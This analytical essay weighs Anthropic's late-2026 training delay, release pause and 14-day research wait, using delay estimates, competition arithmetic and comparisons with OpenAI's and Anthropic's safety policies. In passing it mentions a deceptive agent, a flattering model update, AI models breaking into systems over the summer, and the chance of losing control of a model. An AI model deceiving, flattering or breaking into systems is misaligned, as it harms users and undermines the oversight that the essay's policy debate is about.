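On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several decisions in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Some news reports ran them together, but they restrain different activities:

- **Training.** Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it.
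- **Release.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Some launches slipped as a result.
- **Research.** Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help with research on making later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment.

Anthropic also moved staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. This may be the largest sacrifice, because experienced researchers are hard to replace and the move could slow Anthropic's work long after January.

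Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay could use up half of it. But Anthropic was pausing from a strong position. Three weeks earlier, it had released Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis ranked first. Amodei did not estimate lost revenue for any of the decisions.

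Anthropic went public on November 19, raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading isn't enough to explain the rise, but Anthropic clearly did not have to persuade shareholders to accept a fall in the share price.

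Amodei said no incident had caused the training delay, but Anthropic was under pressure. Nolan describes safety researchers breaking with the company, more than 100 people protesting outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut, and a coalition declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

One reader of the forum LessWrong questioned whether the delay was real, wondering if Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake delay. Outsiders can't settle this from the essay, but Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and other organizations "employee-like access", so they may be able to check.

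### What the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated how much these steps would slow AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.

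| Restraint | What arrives later | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
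| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges, and both sources use the same model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) explains that the group campaigns to postpone superintelligence until 2040, so it isn't neutral. Still, the small numbers make sense. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.

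Waiting periods lose little time for a similar reason, because research continues with the previous model. If a new model makes research r times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w days loses

w(1 − 1/r) days of research at the new speed

Waiting 14 days to use a model that speeds up research by 25% delays research by 2.8 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a harsh critique, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models remain before AI reaches a critical level. Six such waits would delay research by about 17 days, or by 84 days if research stopped completely during each one.

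Amodei wants a much longer delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By Gould and Bostock's figures, Anthropic's 14-day wait would add at most a tenth of a year, and only if the company kept it up. Häggström compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down only to 85.

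The estimates are a poorer measure of the pretraining delay's value, because Anthropic's stated purpose was to secure the model before training it. Its security staff get six extra weeks to do that whether or not the rest of the world slows down. If the delay prevents a theft, it will have been worthwhile even though it postponed the arrival of dangerous AI by only three days.

### How far the comparison with platforms goes

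A platform can measure lost engagement with an A/B test. An AI company has only one next flagship model, so it has no comparison group when it delays the release. It knows how many weeks it waited, but it has to guess at the lost sales and use a simulation to estimate the effect on progress. The loss is therefore about as hard to measure as the main benefit, which may be avoiding a disaster.

Companies can recover some of these losses, as Facebook did after it cut notifications. Fixing a deceptive agent before launch avoids angry customers and lawsuits, and protecting a model's weights keeps competitors from copying an expensive product, so both decisions are partly investments. The 14-day research wait has no comparable return, so it is closer to a true sacrifice, though a small one.

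Customers reward only some kinds of safety. They will pay for an agent that stays within its instructions, because they suffer when it doesn't. They have much less reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help someone attack a stranger, and customers who do legitimate security work may dislike the refusals. Subscriptions therefore don't solve the problem of misuse as well as they might solve the problem of addictive feeds.

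Amodei says the reward can come from employees instead. When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic has asked them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear.

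Mistakes are also harder to undo. Instagram can restore like counts in a day, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days of the launch. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo a break-in or recover stolen weights. It also can't recall a model that people have downloaded, which was the reason Sam Altman gave in July 2025 when OpenAI postponed its first downloadable language model in years for more safety tests. An unnecessary delay of a few weeks is usually a smaller mistake than an irreversible release, unless the delay lets a careless rival take the lead for good.

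### How many rivals must agree

When TikTok made younger teenagers' accounts private, it protected them on TikTok regardless of what Instagram did. Restraint by one AI company doesn't always protect people regardless of what its competitors do. If Anthropic refuses to offer a model that is good at hacking and a competitor sells an equally good one without safeguards, criminals will use the competitor's. The restriction then helps only until someone catches up. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most.

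Accidents are different, because each careful company removes some of the danger. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance per year of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one company halves its risk, the total falls to 8.7%, so most of the danger remains until the others do the same.

The strongest objection to acting alone is that a careful company gives up influence to careless ones. RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on this in a LessWrong comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If things have an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic moves quickly and only 60% when a competitor does, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

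The same numbers make a short delay look much better than stopping. Suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of reaching the most powerful AI first. The overall chance of a good outcome is

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%

If a six-week delay lowers Anthropic's chance of being first to 38%, the total chance of success falls to 67.6%. The extra safety work would make up for that if it raised the chance of success with Anthropic's own model from 80% to just over 81%. So the objection is much stronger against dropping out than against pausing for a few weeks, if six weeks of work can achieve that much.

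The calculation also assumes that Anthropic doesn't speed up its rivals. Mowshowitz thinks it does, because staying ahead to set a good example also pushes other companies to build faster. If Anthropic's participation lowered everyone's odds by more than eight percentage points, the world would be better off without it in the race, even on RogerDearnaley's numbers. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

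Lifland accepts part of the objection but draws a different conclusion. He thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slower development, and that no American company, nor the American industry as a whole, has a lead that long. He would therefore have the United States pause AI research quickly, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

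### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies' safety policies also address competition from rivals with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. It allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

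These conditions are stricter than critics sometimes imply, but they tie OpenAI's minimum level of protection to a rival's behavior. On an invented scale of protection, if OpenAI is at 10 and a rival releases a dangerous model at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more careful than the rival. The requirement about overall risk is meant to prevent such a drop, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that requirement. Even with the clause in place, OpenAI acted alone in scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra while its competitors kept releasing models.

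Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* more fundamentally in February 2026. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its safeguards. The new version drops that unilateral promise and separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It replaced the promise with commitments to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

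Anthropic delayed a training run in November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. This is evidence that it had not abandoned the practice. A promise is still more valuable to outsiders, because it also applies when a pause would hurt the company. Anthropic had the top-ranked model and $81 billion in new capital at the time, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do if it were six months behind.

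### An attempt at a common rule

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is a first attempt at a common American rule. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

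Amodei presents the accord as a sign that good practices spread, since Anthropic had already committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and the accord recommended similar steps. The timing is consistent with this, but break-ins by AI models over the summer had also given the government its own reasons to act. The two deadlines concern oversight, so a company could meet both without delaying any model. None of the six developers is Chinese.

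Amodei therefore wants a law that would let the government block training or release when safety hasn't kept up with capability, along with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to improve the next. He prefers such blocks to limits on the computing power companies use for AI research, because a company could escape a block by making its model safer. Lifland prefers the limits. He doubts anyone can yet judge reliably whether a model is safe enough, so decisions to block one would lead to constant disputes.

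Neither kind of law exists yet. Anthropic plans to start its delayed training run in January if it is satisfied with its progress, possibly before the accord's minimum standards are due.
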